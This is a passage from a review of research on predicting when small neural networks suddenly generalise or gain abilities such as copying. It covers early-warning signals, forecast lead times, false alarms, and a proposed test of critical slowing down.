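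One task was to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The alarm came before generalisation in 11 of the 12 networks that generalised, and missed the other. The second task was to track the depth of nested brackets. Xu lists 15 networks that generalised on it, all between 200 and 65,000 steps after the alarm.

The alarm does little to predict when the gain will come. Two networks learning the command task at the same learning rate both set it off at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu reports that lead time grows as the 1.18 power of the time to grokking, but an alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would give nearly the same result. Its lead would be 1,000 steps for a network that groks at step 2,000 and 99,000 steps for one that groks at step 100,000, which corresponds to a power of 1.17.

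Xu reports no false positives in six control runs, but this means only that none of the controls generalised; the alarm may still have been triggered. In earlier arithmetic runs that never generalised, the measure rose 30- to 50-fold, well past the tenfold mark. Another candidate signal, which measures how closely the changes in the weights follow a single direction, appeared before generalisation on arithmetic and brackets but after it on the command task.

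*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) describes an even earlier signal. Yang fits a clustering model to a network's activity and calculates when the state with all clusters merged becomes unstable. In a grokking network, that state was unstable by step 100, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy moved. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, and none of three networks trained without weight decay generalised.

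An early instability followed by a long wait looks more like slow escape than barrier crossing. The resemblance is only suggestive, though, because the instability is in the clustering model, not in the network's own loss.

### A forecast tested blind

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the most careful test of prediction so far. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds, and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated passage. The warning sign was the first half of the induction mechanism, a head that attends to the previous token.

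The networks gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came 975 steps earlier in the median run, and the order of the alarms matched the order of the gains almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe also trained 15 networks that could not gain the ability, because their language had no repetition or because they had only one layer, and none of them set off the alarm.

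Howe then fixed the rule, recorded it publicly and trained new networks. The forecast, an interval 300 steps wide, contained the gain in all ten runs of a wider network with less repetition in its data, and in nine of ten runs on a different language.

Howe next designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without repetition. The alarm went off in all ten networks that could not learn to copy. When Howe also required an early sign of copying, these false alarms disappeared and the median warning was still 1,900 steps.

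The fixed interval of 975 steps also failed when training settings changed. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between alarm and gain about 2.3 times as long. Howe then predicted instead that the gain would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This held in all five runs of a further blind test, but it is much less precise. The forecast for an alarm at step 5,500 would be a gain between about steps 6,100 and 7,500, which covers most of the range in the original 30 runs.

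These results favour hidden progress, because one necessary part of the mechanism forms before the ability appears. They can be explained without a phase transition. The method also requires knowing the mechanism in advance, and nobody knows it for most abilities of large models.

Howe's attempts at a more general alarm for grokking were less successful. A spectral measure computed without the right answers gave 34,200 steps of warning at first, but produced false alarms in a confirmation test. Alarms adjusted to avoid false positives stopped giving useful warning when the training method changed.

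### The missing test of critical slowing down

Apparently, no one published a test in 2025 or 2026 of whether a network recovers more slowly from disturbances as a sudden gain approaches. Truong and colleagues mention this effect, called critical slowing down, only as an analogy, and their formula describes entropy falling at an increasing rate. The entropy takes about 8,400 steps to fall from 0.75 to 0.65, then falls the last 0.041 nearly three times as fast. Howe writes that Hennick and Corlouer have proposed warning signs based on a version of heat capacity, which in physics measures fluctuations in energy, but they report neither lead times nor false-alarm rates.

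Researchers could run such a test by copying a network at several points on a plateau, nudging each copy's weights, and measuring how quickly it returns to the original network's path. In a valley, the effect of the nudge should fade, more slowly as the valley flattens. Near a saddle point, part of the effect should grow, so the test would also help distinguish a metastable state from slow escape. It would need control networks that never gain the ability, because recovery might slow during any long run.

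Critical slowing down depends on how close a control parameter is to its critical value. Bi and colleagues found a boundary for modular addition at a training fraction near 0.4, so a cleaner test would let networks settle at a series of fractions approaching that boundary, then measure how quickly each recovers from a disturbance. They also found that variation between seeds peaks near the boundary, but this peak appears across finished networks, so it can't be used to predict a gain within a single run.
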